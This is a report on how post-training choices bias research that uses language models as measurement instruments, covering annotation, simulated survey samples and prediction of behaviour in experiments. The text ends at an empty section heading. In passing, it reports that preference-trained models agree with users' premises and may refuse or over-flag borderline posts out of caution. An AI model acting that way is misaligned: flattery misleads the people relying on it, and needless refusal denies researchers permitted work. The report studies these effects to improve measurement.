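# How Post-Training Choices Confound Research That Uses Language Models as Measurement Instruments

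## How social scientists measure with language models, and what post-training changes

A large language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given some text. It writes by picking a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In the past few years, social scientists have begun using these models as measurement instruments. They give a model a newspaper article, a social media post or a survey question, and treat its output as data.

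Nearly all the language models that social scientists use have gone through post-training, in which a developer further trains a text predictor, called a base model, to be a helpful, cautious and agreeable assistant. This mostly benefits people who chat with the model. But habits that suit an assistant can raise or lower a researcher's estimate of how many posts in a sample are hateful, or of what share of pensioners oppose a new tax, and the researcher neither chooses nor sees this effect.

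Social scientists most often use language models for annotation (also called coding or labelling), in which the model assigns the categories of a codebook to texts. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) quotes a prompt from a study by Rathje and colleagues, "Is the following post offensive?", which the model had to answer with a 1 or a 0. Other researchers use the model as a simulated respondent. For example, a prompt describes a retired Republican voter in Ohio, and the model rates the Democratic Party from 0 to 100 in that voter's place. A few thousand such replies make up a "silicon sample". Others use the model to forecast, such as by estimating the probability that a government will fall before the end of the year or that a planned experiment will find an effect.

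Researchers usually go on to analyze a model's outputs. In one study from the collection that Desai and colleagues examined, Hur and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the sentiment of people's writing, then used the ratings in a regression to predict depressive symptoms three weeks later. A downstream estimate is a figure that researchers compute from the model's outputs, such as a prevalence, a regression coefficient or a treatment effect. Readers usually remember this figure from the study, and any errors in the outputs carry over into it.

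### From predicting text to pleasing a user

In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through trillions of words of text, most of it from the web, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo 2026), a guide for researchers, gives the example of the phrase "The study found that", after which a model might assign a probability of 8 per cent to "participants", 6 per cent to "women", 5 per cent to "men", and smaller amounts to thousands of other continuations. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise p, the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is −log p.

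Pretraining rewards a model only for matching what people wrote, whether it was true or false, polite or rude. This appeals to social scientists because the spread of a base model's continuations reflects, to some degree, the spread of opinion and error among the people who wrote the text, although people who write on the web are a poor sample of any population.

Base models are awkward to use, however. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

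Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant in up to three stages. Instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) keeps the pretraining objective of predicting the next word but applies it to good replies to instructions. InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human annotators, according to Barolo; current developers often use millions, many of them written by other models. This training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of reply found in the demonstrations and less likely to give kinds that are absent, such as a shrug or an insult.

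Preference optimisation works on whole replies. Raters, who may be people or other models, see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a statistical model turns their choices into scores. The usual one goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Following the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, write r(A) for the score of reply A. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

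and a gap of one point means that A wins about 73 per cent of comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these scores, and the developer trains the language model to write replies that score well, normally with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from the comparisons themselves.

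Preference training can make a majority taste crowd out a minority one. In the textbook form of the problem, the ideal solution multiplies the old probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score and β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model writes A and B equally often before this stage, and A scores one point higher, which corresponds to raters preferring it in 73 per cent of comparisons. With β = 1, the trained model will write A 73 per cent of the time, which happens to match the raters. With β = 0.5 it will write A 88 per cent of the time, and with β = 0.25, 98 per cent, so B almost disappears even though raters preferred it in more than a quarter of comparisons. Real training only approximates this solution, but it shifts the output in the same direction.

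Reasoning training, the newest stage, trains the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers and rewards it for correct final answers on checkable tasks, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. It does not reward the model for answering as a typical person would. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) suggest that base models may capture the rules of thumb and biases that shape human decisions, and that reasoning training then overwrites them with correct answers. This would help users solve maths problems but make the model less useful to researchers who want to simulate the mistakes people make on them.

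Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how far the output distribution moves at each stage for one family of models, Olmo 3. They could do this because the developer released the intermediate versions. Each of 13 versions, all with 7 billion parameters, wrote 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries to contested questions of value, and the researchers measured how far apart in meaning the replies to the same prompt were. All the routes in the table start from the same base model. The middle columns give the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

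| Route | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Two models with the same sequence of training stages lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues connect this with the training data, noting that the Think demonstrations came from only two teacher models and the Instruct demonstrations from a wider mix. The comparison is not quite clean, since the Instruct route began from the already narrowed Think model and regained some variety, but it is still evidence against blaming any one method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds further evidence from experiments in which supervised fine-tuning brought variety closer to its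 target both when it started too high and when it started too low.

On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the Think model lost 78 per cent of the base model's variety, more than its average loss. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the written reasoning while the model answered, the variety did not return, so a researcher cannot undo the narrowing by switching the reasoning off. These results come from free text written by small models, and variety in wording or meaning is related to, but not the same as, variety in survey answers. Part of the loss is also just the removal of wrong answers.

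### Preference training as a survey of raters

The replies that preference optimisation rewards depend on who compares them and what the developer has told those people to look for. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) therefore treats RLHF as a form of survey research. The developer selects respondents, tells them how to understand the question, collects their judgments and aggregates them, much as a polling firm would, but uses the result as a training signal instead of publishing it in a table. The paper also treats RLHF as content moderation, because the same judgments determine which outputs the model may produce.

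D'Alonzo and colleagues critically read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017, focusing on how the company chose and instructed its raters. They conclude that the practice falls short of the standards of survey research. Raters are told in advance what counts as "good" behaviour, and developers filter out disagreement or reduce it to a single verdict. It is also unclear which population the raters represent and whether their choices measure what the developer intends. This method can cover only what a company discloses, and D'Alonzo and colleagues consider that disclosure insufficient.

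*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, considers whether the problem starts earlier, in how raters form their answers. Sixty years of behavioural research have shown that people readily answer questions on which they hold no opinion, make up preferences on the spot and interpret the same question differently. If raters do this too, training may teach the model quirks of the questionnaire as though they were human values. The paper argues that this could happen and proposes ways to detect it, but leaves open how much it happens.

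*Helpful or Safe?* reports a small test that re-scored 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of compared replies. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the collection's verdicts on 73.0 and 74.6 per cent of pairs. A scorer trained on safety judgments agreed on 45.2 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance. A model trained on these verdicts therefore learns much about helpfulness but almost nothing about safety. Another collection would balance the two differently, and a social scientist who uses the finished model has no say in which collection the developer picked.

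Rewards of this kind could distort measurements in several ways, though this reasoning does not prove that they do. If the developer's rules punish a harmful reply more than a needless warning, the model learns to err on the side of caution, and as a coder it may then flag borderline posts as hateful or refuse to code them. A bias towards positivity could come from raters' preference for warmth. Lambert contrasts two replies to someone panicking about a presentation, one that tells the person to stop overthinking it and one that acknowledges the stress and offers a plan. Preference training favours the second manner, and a simulated respondent with that manner may be nicer than the people it represents. Agreeableness has a similar origin. Barolo describes how models that learn to seem helpful come to agree with the user's premises, which makes them poor instruments for leading questions.

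Hedging (giving probabilities or ratings closer to the middle than the evidence warrants) is harder to predict from raters' incentives. Raters who cannot check a claim will probably forgive "it depends" more readily than a confident mistake, and a forecaster trained on their ratings would drift towards 50 per cent. But raters might equally be impressed by confidence, in which case training would move probabilities towards 0 or 100 per cent. Measurement is therefore especially necessary for hedging.

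### Validity, reliability and their relatives

In this report, a measurement instrument is the whole procedure that turns a text or question into a number: the model version, the prompt, the settings and the rule for reading the output. Changing the prompt therefore makes it a different instrument, even if the model is the same.

Validity means that the number reflects the concept the researcher wants to measure. Reliability means that repeated measurements of the same thing give consistent numbers. A model that labels every angry post offensive every time it is run is reliable but not valid. Researchers often set a model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to zero to get the same answer each time. This helps with reliability but does not remove a bias that post-training has put into every answer.

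Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, add terms for whole findings. A finding is replicable if the same data, code and model yield it again. It is robust if the same data yield a similar finding under another reasonable model, version or prompt. It is reproducible if the same model yields a similar finding on new data. Some disciplines swap the definitions of replicability and reproducibility.

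Errors also differ in how much they distort a study's conclusions. Suppose that 20 per cent of the posts from each of two parties are offensive. A model that flags 30 per cent of both overstates the prevalence but still correctly shows no difference between the parties. If it flags 35 per cent of one party's posts and 25 per cent of the other's, the study will report a ten-point gap that does not exist. Methodologists call this differential error, because the size of the error depends on the variable under study. A tendency towards caution could easily produce it, for instance if one party's supporters write more often about topics that developers have taught the model to handle with care.

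### Matched pairs and model swaps

When a model's figures differ from those of human coders, post-training is only one possible cause. The pretraining data may have included little text on the topic, or the model may be too small for the task. Researchers can isolate the effect of post-training by giving the same task to a base model and the post-trained model made from it. The two share pretraining data, size and architecture, so a difference between them is due to post-training. Binz and colleagues do this on a large scale, comparing post-trained models with their base models on records of behavioural experiments. They remark that most earlier studies of models as stand-ins for people used post-trained models, which are easier to obtain and prompt.

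Differences in prompting can confound a comparison between a base model and its post-trained version. An assistant is trained to respond to a user's message, while a base model is trained to continue a document, so a researcher who words the prompt differently for each changes both the prompt and the model. Using the same prompt avoids this but may put one model at a disadvantage. Binz and colleagues repeated their comparison with several prompt formats and got the same result. Sampling settings raise the same problem. Karouzos and colleagues ran all their models at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended value for the base model is 1.0. A matched pair also can't show which stage of post-training caused a difference. That requires the intermediate versions, which few developers publish. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model family that Karouzos and colleagues used, documents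 the separate stages from the base model onwards.

Lack of access to base models is a more serious limit. Researchers can study matched pairs only when a developer releases the base model, which makers of commercial models seldom do. The published studies that Desai and colleagues collected most often used OpenAI models. The cleanest evidence about post-training therefore comes largely from models other than those used in the published studies.

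In a model swap, the researcher repeats a measurement with another model and keeps the data, codebook and analysis fixed. This is easy to do with any model the researcher can access, but it shows only that models differ, not why. GPT-4 and a Llama model differ in pretraining data, size and architecture as well as in post-training, and swapping them cannot separate the effects of these differences. Comparing successive versions of a company's product has the same problem, because outsiders rarely know what the company changed. A swap is still well suited to testing robustness. If a regression coefficient changes sign when one reputable model replaces another, the finding is unreliable whatever the cause.

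### What researchers check in practice

Desai and colleagues examined which checks authors report. They screened 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in eight flagship journals in political science, sociology, psychology and general behavioural science. A keyword search narrowed these to 246. In 27 of those, researchers had prompted a model for a number or category that measured a social concept. The 27 papers contained 50 such measurement tasks, of which 47 involved annotation and 3 involved simulated respondents. None involved forecasting, and none of the 27 papers came from the three sociology journals. Desai and colleagues rated the model's output as highly central to the paper's claims in 38 of the 50 tasks.

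For 8 tasks the authors reported no validation at all, and 5 of those 8 fed the main analysis. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had it in only one of the six forms that Desai and colleagues distinguish. The usual form was convergent validity, which means agreement with another measure of the same concept, most often labels by human coders. (The paper counts 39 such tasks in its text and 38 in a figure.)

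Comparison with human coders is a sensible place to start, but the comparisons in these papers would often miss a bias from post-training. Many papers reported percentage agreement or a correlation. With 90 per cent agreement, the other 10 per cent may all be errors in the same direction, as one would expect from an overcautious coder. Some validation samples were also tiny. One had 50 posts out of 68,000; if 4 per cent of posts belong to the category of interest, a sample of that size will contain about two of them.

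For 29 tasks, researchers only named the concept in a word or short phrase, as Rathje and colleagues did with "offensive" in their prompt. The model's own notion of the word then defines the concept. Desai and colleagues call that notion an opaque aggregate of patterns in training data. For a word like "offensive", those data surely include the judgments of raters whom a developer had told what to consider harmful.

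The audit covers top journals and stops in September 2025, so it describes early and presumably careful adopters using models that are now old. A reporting checklist for behavioural science has appeared since. The adopters reported the prompt for 45 of the 50 tasks, but a rule for turning the model's text into a number for only 6. They reported how they handled refusals and other unusable replies, which amount to missing data, for 21. They named a model for 48 tasks, but for commercial models the name was often just "ChatGPT", which has covered many versions with different post-training, so a reader would not know which version to use to repeat the measurement.

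## Predicting participants in behavioural experiments: base models against post-trained ones

Binz and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far of matched pairs of base and post-trained models, measuring how well they predict what individual people did in psychology experiments. This bears directly on simulated participants, because a model can stand in for people only if the probability it gives to each response is close to the rate at which people give it, mistakes included.

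### The data and the score

Binz and colleagues publicly asked for data on social media, and researchers submitted their experiments through a shared code repository. The resulting dataset, Psych-201, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, including gambling tasks, memory tests, moral dilemmas, economic games and judgments about language. Each record is a plain-text transcript of one person's whole session, with the instructions, everything the person saw and every response.

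In one of these transcripts, the instructions tell the participant to press E if a compound word exists in English and R if it does not. The session then runs as follows.

| Word shown | Key the participant pressed | Correct key |
|---|---|---|
| descentmajor | R | R |
| bunkpunk | R | R |
| seaplane | R | E |
| bloodshed | E | E |
| westscheme | R | R |

The participant got "seaplane" wrong, so a model that gives the correct answer, E, a probability of 99 per cent at that point reflects accurate knowledge of English but is a poor model of this person.

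The score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the same −log p that serves as the penalty in pretraining, but counted only over the participant's responses. Lower is better. With two options, a model that always gives each a probability of 50 per cent scores 0.69. Suppose that people press E on 70 per cent of trials of one kind and R on the rest. A model that gives E a probability of 70 per cent every time scores 0.61 on average. A model that gives E 95 per cent scores 0.93, worse than guessing, because the penalty is so large on the trials where people press R. Both models still predict the response correctly 70 per cent of the time if only their most probable response is counted.

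Binz and colleagues compared the two models in each pair using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual values. Here the difference is the post-trained model's average NLL minus the base model's, so a positive d means that post-training made the predictions worse. They computed d for each experiment and then averaged the results, which gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small.

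### How much fit post-training costs

The pairs came from three families of openly released models: Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. The base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison. On average, predictions were worse by d = 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that developers had further trained to process images. The vision result is a little surprising because learning to process images has no obvious connection with being agreeable or correct. Perhaps the vision training included some instruction tuning, or perhaps almost any further training makes a model's output less like the text people write, but this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

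These figures probably overstate how well the post-trained models predict participants in ordinary use. Binz and colleagues gave every model the bare transcript, because even the post-trained models did better that way. When they wrapped the transcript in the chat format that each post-trained model normally receives, its predictions got worse, most of all in the Qwen3 family. A researcher who uses a chat product cannot avoid that format.

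The gap has also widened over time. For instruction-tuned Qwen models it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people with each generation. The assistants have therefore not kept the full benefit of better pretraining, at least in one company's products. This does not show that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones did, because the gap would also widen if only the base models improved.

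Every domain showed a loss, but the size varied. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a news report on the study, gives average losses of 0.18 for psycholinguistics, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on psycholinguistic tasks because they are models of human language, and that post-training moves them away from it. For reasoning tasks, they suggest that post-training replaces human rules of thumb with correct answers. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test either.

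### Are post-trained models merely too certain?

Overconfidence could explain the whole pattern. Post-training tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs, and the example with 70 and 95 per cent shows how heavily NLL penalises that. If this were the only change, a post-trained model's predictions would still reflect what people tend to do, but with too much confidence, and a researcher could correct them by flattening the probabilities.

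Binz and colleagues tested this on the experiments with discrete options by measuring accuracy, the share of trials on which the model's most probable response is the one the person gave. Sharpening a distribution makes the most probable response more probable but never changes which response that is, so accuracy should stay the same. Accuracy fell, so on some trials post-training must have replaced the response people give with another as the model's most probable one. Preference optimisation can do this. For example, if people choose A 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, and raters score A one point higher, the formula in the previous section with β = 0.5 moves A to 83 per cent.

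The accuracy test rules out excess certainty as the sole cause, but it doesn't show how much of the loss excess certainty explains. One could estimate that share by fitting a single flattening factor for each model and measuring how much of the gap in NLL remains. Binz and colleagues did not report this analysis.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared another set of matched pairs using a score that penalises overconfidence much less. They had 120 pairs from 23 model families predict 10,050 human decisions in games of several rounds, such as haggling over a price or deciding whether to trust a seller. They scored each model by the correlation between its probabilities and what people did, so a model can be far too confident and still score well if its probabilities rise and fall with people's decisions. The table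 gives the number of pairs in which the base model did better and the number in which the post-trained model did, excluding pairs in which either model gave valid answers less than 80 per cent of its probability on average, or in which neither predicted people even moderately well.

| Decisions to predict | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
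| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, all rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, all rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| Two-player matrix games, repeated | 81 | 13 |
| Two-player matrix games, played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the repeated games, base models beat their post-trained counterparts by almost ten to one, and still by five to one when both models in a pair received identical plain text. Overconfidence alone would be unlikely to produce this result under this score, so the result agrees with the accuracy test.

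In the bottom rows, however, where people make a single decision with no history behind it, the post-trained model usually predicts them better. Shapira and colleagues explain this by the post-trained models' pull towards textbook behaviour. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlate at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the game-theory solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The post-trained models' predictions are closer to that solution than the base models' are (an average correlation of 0.41 against 0.28). Once a game has a history, people retaliate, return favours and bear grudges, so textbook behaviour predicts their choices less well.

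Binz and colleagues, by contrast, found a loss in every domain, including risky choice. The different scores may explain some of this discrepancy. A post-trained model can correctly predict which lottery most people prefer but give it a probability of 99 per cent when only 70 per cent choose it. Such a model could beat its base model on correlation and still do much worse on NLL. If so, excess certainty does matter for simple one-off choices, and the more serious change, in which response the model predicts, appears mainly where behaviour departs from textbook predictions. This is a guess, because nobody has yet scored the same pairs of models on the same tasks with both measures.

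### Telling the model who the participant is

Researchers who want a model to sound like a particular person usually describe that person in the prompt. Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 to test whether this helps predict the actual person's behaviour. They put a short mock interview before each transcript, covering the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores, where the data included them.

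Giving the models information about participants, such as their age, made almost no difference to how well they predicted behaviour. The effect ranged from d = −0.02, a slight worsening, in a small instruction-tuned Llama model to d = 0.02 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and it was similar for base and post-trained models. The result also held in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behaviour, so a model that could use the information should have predicted better.

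However, personal details may add little in this test because the transcripts already contain so much about each participant. By the fiftieth trial, the model has 49 earlier responses from the same person, which probably reveal more about how that person gambles or learns than their nationality does. When a model simulates a survey respondent, it has only the description. The null result therefore counts against the claim that a few demographic facts turn a model into a copy of an individual. It does not show whether such prompts can reproduce the spread of answers in a population, where post-trained models have the separate problem that their answers are less varied.

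### Training a model on human choices

Training after pretraining need not make a model less like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, further trained the Llama 3.1 70B base model on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The procedure resembles instruction tuning, but the examples are experimental sessions, and the model is penalised only for mispredicting the participants' responses. It therefore learns to predict a wrong answer where people tend to give one.

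On participants it had not seen, Centaur's NLL was 0.44, against 0.58 for the base model. Centaur also did better on experiments that differed from its training data. When a familiar task about spaceships became one about magic carpets, its NLL was 0.51, against the base model's 0.63. On a gambling task with three options, where the closest training examples had two, its NLL was 0.42, against 0.62 for the base model.

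In the 2026 study, Centaur improved on its base model by an average of d = 0.28 on Psych-201 tasks outside its training set, twice the average loss from reasoning training. The standard error is 0.10, so the true improvement could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.5.

The same group built Centaur and both datasets, so replication by others matters. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller base models on Psych-101 and tested them on 18 experiments from Psych-201. For the eight Qwen and Llama models, training lowered the average NLL on these new experiments by 0.08 to 0.12, but the effect varied by task. One Llama model's NLL fell from 1.85 to 1.07 on a task about interpreting language, while a small Qwen model's rose from 0.28 to 0.63 on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour.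 Only three of the 14 trained models predicted the new experiments better than Qwen3 14B did without this training, so for an unfamiliar task a larger base model may work as well as a smaller one trained on behavioural data.

Oh and Gobet also found that extra training does not always improve predictions. On the Psych-101 tasks, where lower scores are better, the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 0.92. Hermes, a general assistant of the same size, scored 0.98, and Nemotron, which its developer trained for reasoning, scored 1.43. Even training on human data can fail if it has the wrong target. The 8-billion-parameter version of Socrates, a model trained to predict how people with a given profile answer in survey experiments, scored 15.07. This is so much worse than guessing that the model had probably come to treat responses in this format as very unlikely.

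Critics have objected that Centaur could predict well without using the task, just by continuing the sequence of key presses, because people often repeat themselves. In earlier tests on a few experiments, Centaur kept much of its accuracy when researchers deleted most of the prompt. Oh and Gobet ran a larger version of these tests on 27 experiments with their own models. Without the instructions, the models kept 84 per cent of their advantage over guessing. They did worse than guessing when placeholders such as "some points" replaced what participants saw and the feedback they got. So the predictions depend on the task, at least on average and for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

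The harm therefore comes from what post-training rewards. Rewarding correct and pleasing answers leads a model to predict correct and pleasing behaviour from people. Rewarding accurate predictions of people makes a model better at predicting them, but few social scientists use models trained this way.

### What a small average means for a single study

The effect size d is a poor guide to the error in a downstream estimate. It compares the loss with the spread in how predictable individual responses are, and that spread is large for any model, so losses of 0.07 to 0.16 look negligible by psychology's usual standards.

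Suppose that 40 per cent of people choose a risky option under one wording of a problem and 60 per cent under another. A model that predicts both rates exactly has an average NLL of 0.673. A second model predicts 50 per cent under both wordings and scores 0.693. Computed over single responses in the usual way, the difference is d = 0.14, the same as the average loss from reasoning training. Yet the second model predicts no treatment effect, when the true effect is 20 percentage points. A third model, which predicts 30 and 70 per cent, loses about as much fit as the second but doubles the effect. A researcher who knew only the loss of fit could not tell whether the model had missed the effect or exaggerated it.

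The averages also cover very different tasks. A post-trained model may be better for simulating a one-off choice between lotteries, while a base model would almost certainly be better for simulating a long negotiation. For anything in between, the only safe way to choose is to compare the models' predictions with a sample of human responses to the same task.

Closed frontier models have no public base version, so nobody outside the companies can measure how much post-training reduced their ability to predict people. Even among open models, the latest Qwen generations have no public base models in the largest sizes. The best predictor of people that Binz and colleagues found was an older model, Qwen2.5-72B. Shapira and colleagues found that the base models' advantage in repeated games grew with model size, and in the Qwen results the gap grew with each generation. Both trends suggest that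 post-training also makes closed models worse at predicting people, perhaps by a larger margin, but this is an extrapolation.

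## Simulating public opinion: lost variety and exaggerated group differences

Survey researchers want to know the spread of answers in a population and the differences between its groups, and rarely need to know how one person will answer. A simulated sample can get the spread and group differences right while being wrong about most individuals. It can also predict the typical answer well but get the spread and group differences wrong.

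Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) made the founding claim for silicon samples in *Out of One, Many*, using GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They argued that a model trained on text from all kinds of people contains many biases at once, and that describing a person in the prompt brings out the ones that fit. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely a model reproduces the attitudes of different groups and the links between those attitudes.

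For each participant in a real US survey, they wrote a short first-person backstory from the person's demographic data, and GPT-3 continued it with an answer. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the simulated result is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

summed over all backstories. P(B), the share of each kind of person, comes from a representative survey, so it does not matter that some kinds of people write more on the web than others. P(V | B) comes from the model, and the result is only as good as the model's spread of answers for each kind of person.

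In one test, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 list four words to describe supporters of each US party, as human participants had done. They then hired 2,873 people to judge the lists. The judges thought a human had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes this version of GPT-3 as an early base model with little alignment training. The founding evidence therefore does not cover the post-trained models that most researchers have used since.

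### Emulation and estimation

A researcher can get a distribution of answers from a model in two ways. In emulation, the model answers many times as one person, and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the researcher asks the model what percentage of a group would choose each option. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, argue that studies of simulated opinion have disagreed partly because they confused these two tasks. They tested both on three matched pairs of models, one from the Qwen3 family and two from Olmo 3.

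The questions were 59 four-option items from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey on economic inequality. To emulate a respondent, a base model continued an interview transcript, while a post-trained model was instructed to simulate a survey participant. Each model wrote 100 free-text replies per question without seeing the options, and another language model then sorted the replies into those options. The researchers did this once for Americans in general and once for each of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes.

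They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. In the hypothetical example below, the second column shows how people describe their household's finances, and the third shows a model's replies.

| Answer | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live comfortably | 35% | 15% | 20 |
| Meet expenses with a little left over | 30% | 60% | 30 |
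| Just meet expenses | 25% | 20% | 5 |
| Cannot meet expenses | 10% | 5% | 5 |

The differences add up to 60 points, so the distance is 0.30, meaning that 30 per cent of the model's answers would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no answers in common.

The next table gives the average distance from the human answers over all seven conditions. Lower is better.

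| Pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base model was the better emulator in every pair and every condition, while the post-trained model was usually the better estimator. Post-training seems to have preserved the larger models' information about public opinion, or made it easier to extract, while making their individual replies a worse sample of that opinion. The smallest pair is an exception because its post-trained model estimated the opinions of the general population better than its base model did (0.175 against 0.235) but those of very conservative people much worse (0.370 against 0.268).

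For comparison, giving each of the four options 25 per cent, whatever the question, scores 0.271. All three post-trained models emulated people far worse than that. The base models did only about as well as the even split on this measure, but they beat it in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps along the scale each misplaced answer would have to move. This means their misplaced answers mostly landed close to the right option.

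The post-trained models did badly because they kept writing nearly the same reply. Their replies to the same question shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences as the base models' replies did, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues raised the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

Part of the gap could come from the prompts, which differed within each pair. For a described group, the instruction was to give "the response that a person with the following attribute would give", which may elicit the most typical answer. But the wording cannot explain the whole gap, because the instruction for Americans in general was to give the full range of opinion, and the larger Olmo model still had an error of 0.429, against 0.253 for its base model.

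### Groups that differ too little or too much

To see whether the models reproduced the differences between the six groups, Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between the answers of each of the 15 pairs of groups. They did this for the human answers and for each model's, and compared the results.

| Model | Size of group differences (human = 1) | Correlation with human differences |
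|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 2.24 | 0.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 2.01 | 0.35 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 2.06 | 0.59 |

Base models produced differences between groups about 70 per cent as large as the human ones, and post-trained models produced differences roughly twice as large as the human ones. A political scientist who measured polarisation with one of these post-trained models would conclude that a country is about twice as divided as it is. In the largest pair of models, the base and post-trained versions were about equally good at ranking which groups are furthest apart, so post-training mainly changed the size of the differences in that pair.

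The figure for base models probably makes them look better than they are. With about 80 usable replies per question and group, two groups with identical opinions would differ by roughly 0.1 by chance alone, and this noise inflates the group differences measured in base models. It inflates them less in post-trained models, whose replies vary less. The doubling also comes from a single study of three pairs, with economic questions and mostly political groups. Results may differ for groups that are less sharply divided in politics.

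### Two explanations

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the assistant persona may be the cause. On this account, a base model can continue a text in the voice of any of the people whose writing it learned from, and post-training narrows this range to a single character, the helpful assistant. A post-trained model told to answer as a Republican then produces an assistant's impression of a Republican, which varies little and relies on stereotypes. The account also explains the good estimates, because a helpful assistant answers factual questions about public opinion as accurately as it can.

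They also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training just lowers the entropy of the output. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its options. Lower entropy can exaggerate group differences without any persona. Suppose 60 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans agree with a statement, and post-training squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. The shares become 69 and 31 per cent, and the gap grows from 20 points to 38, close to the doubling in the table.

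When both groups lean strongly the same way, however, the same operation shrinks the gap. If 90 and 80 per cent agree, the shares become 99 and 94 per cent, and a gap of 10 points falls to about 5. The published data could therefore be used to test whether reduced entropy fully explains the exaggerated differences. If it does, post-trained models should exaggerate differences on questions where the groups take opposite sides and understate them where both lean strongly the same way. A stereotyped persona could exaggerate them on both kinds of question. Grief-Albert and colleagues did not report results by kind of question. Their two proposed tests are to find the training stage at which the variety disappears and to check whether replies for different groups pass through shared internal representations in the model.

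Earlier evidence gives some reason to doubt that lower entropy fully explains the effects of post-training. In the Psych-201 behavioural experiments, post-training also changed which response a model ranked first, which lower entropy alone cannot do. Nobody has yet checked whether the same happens in opinion surveys.

### Missing hostility

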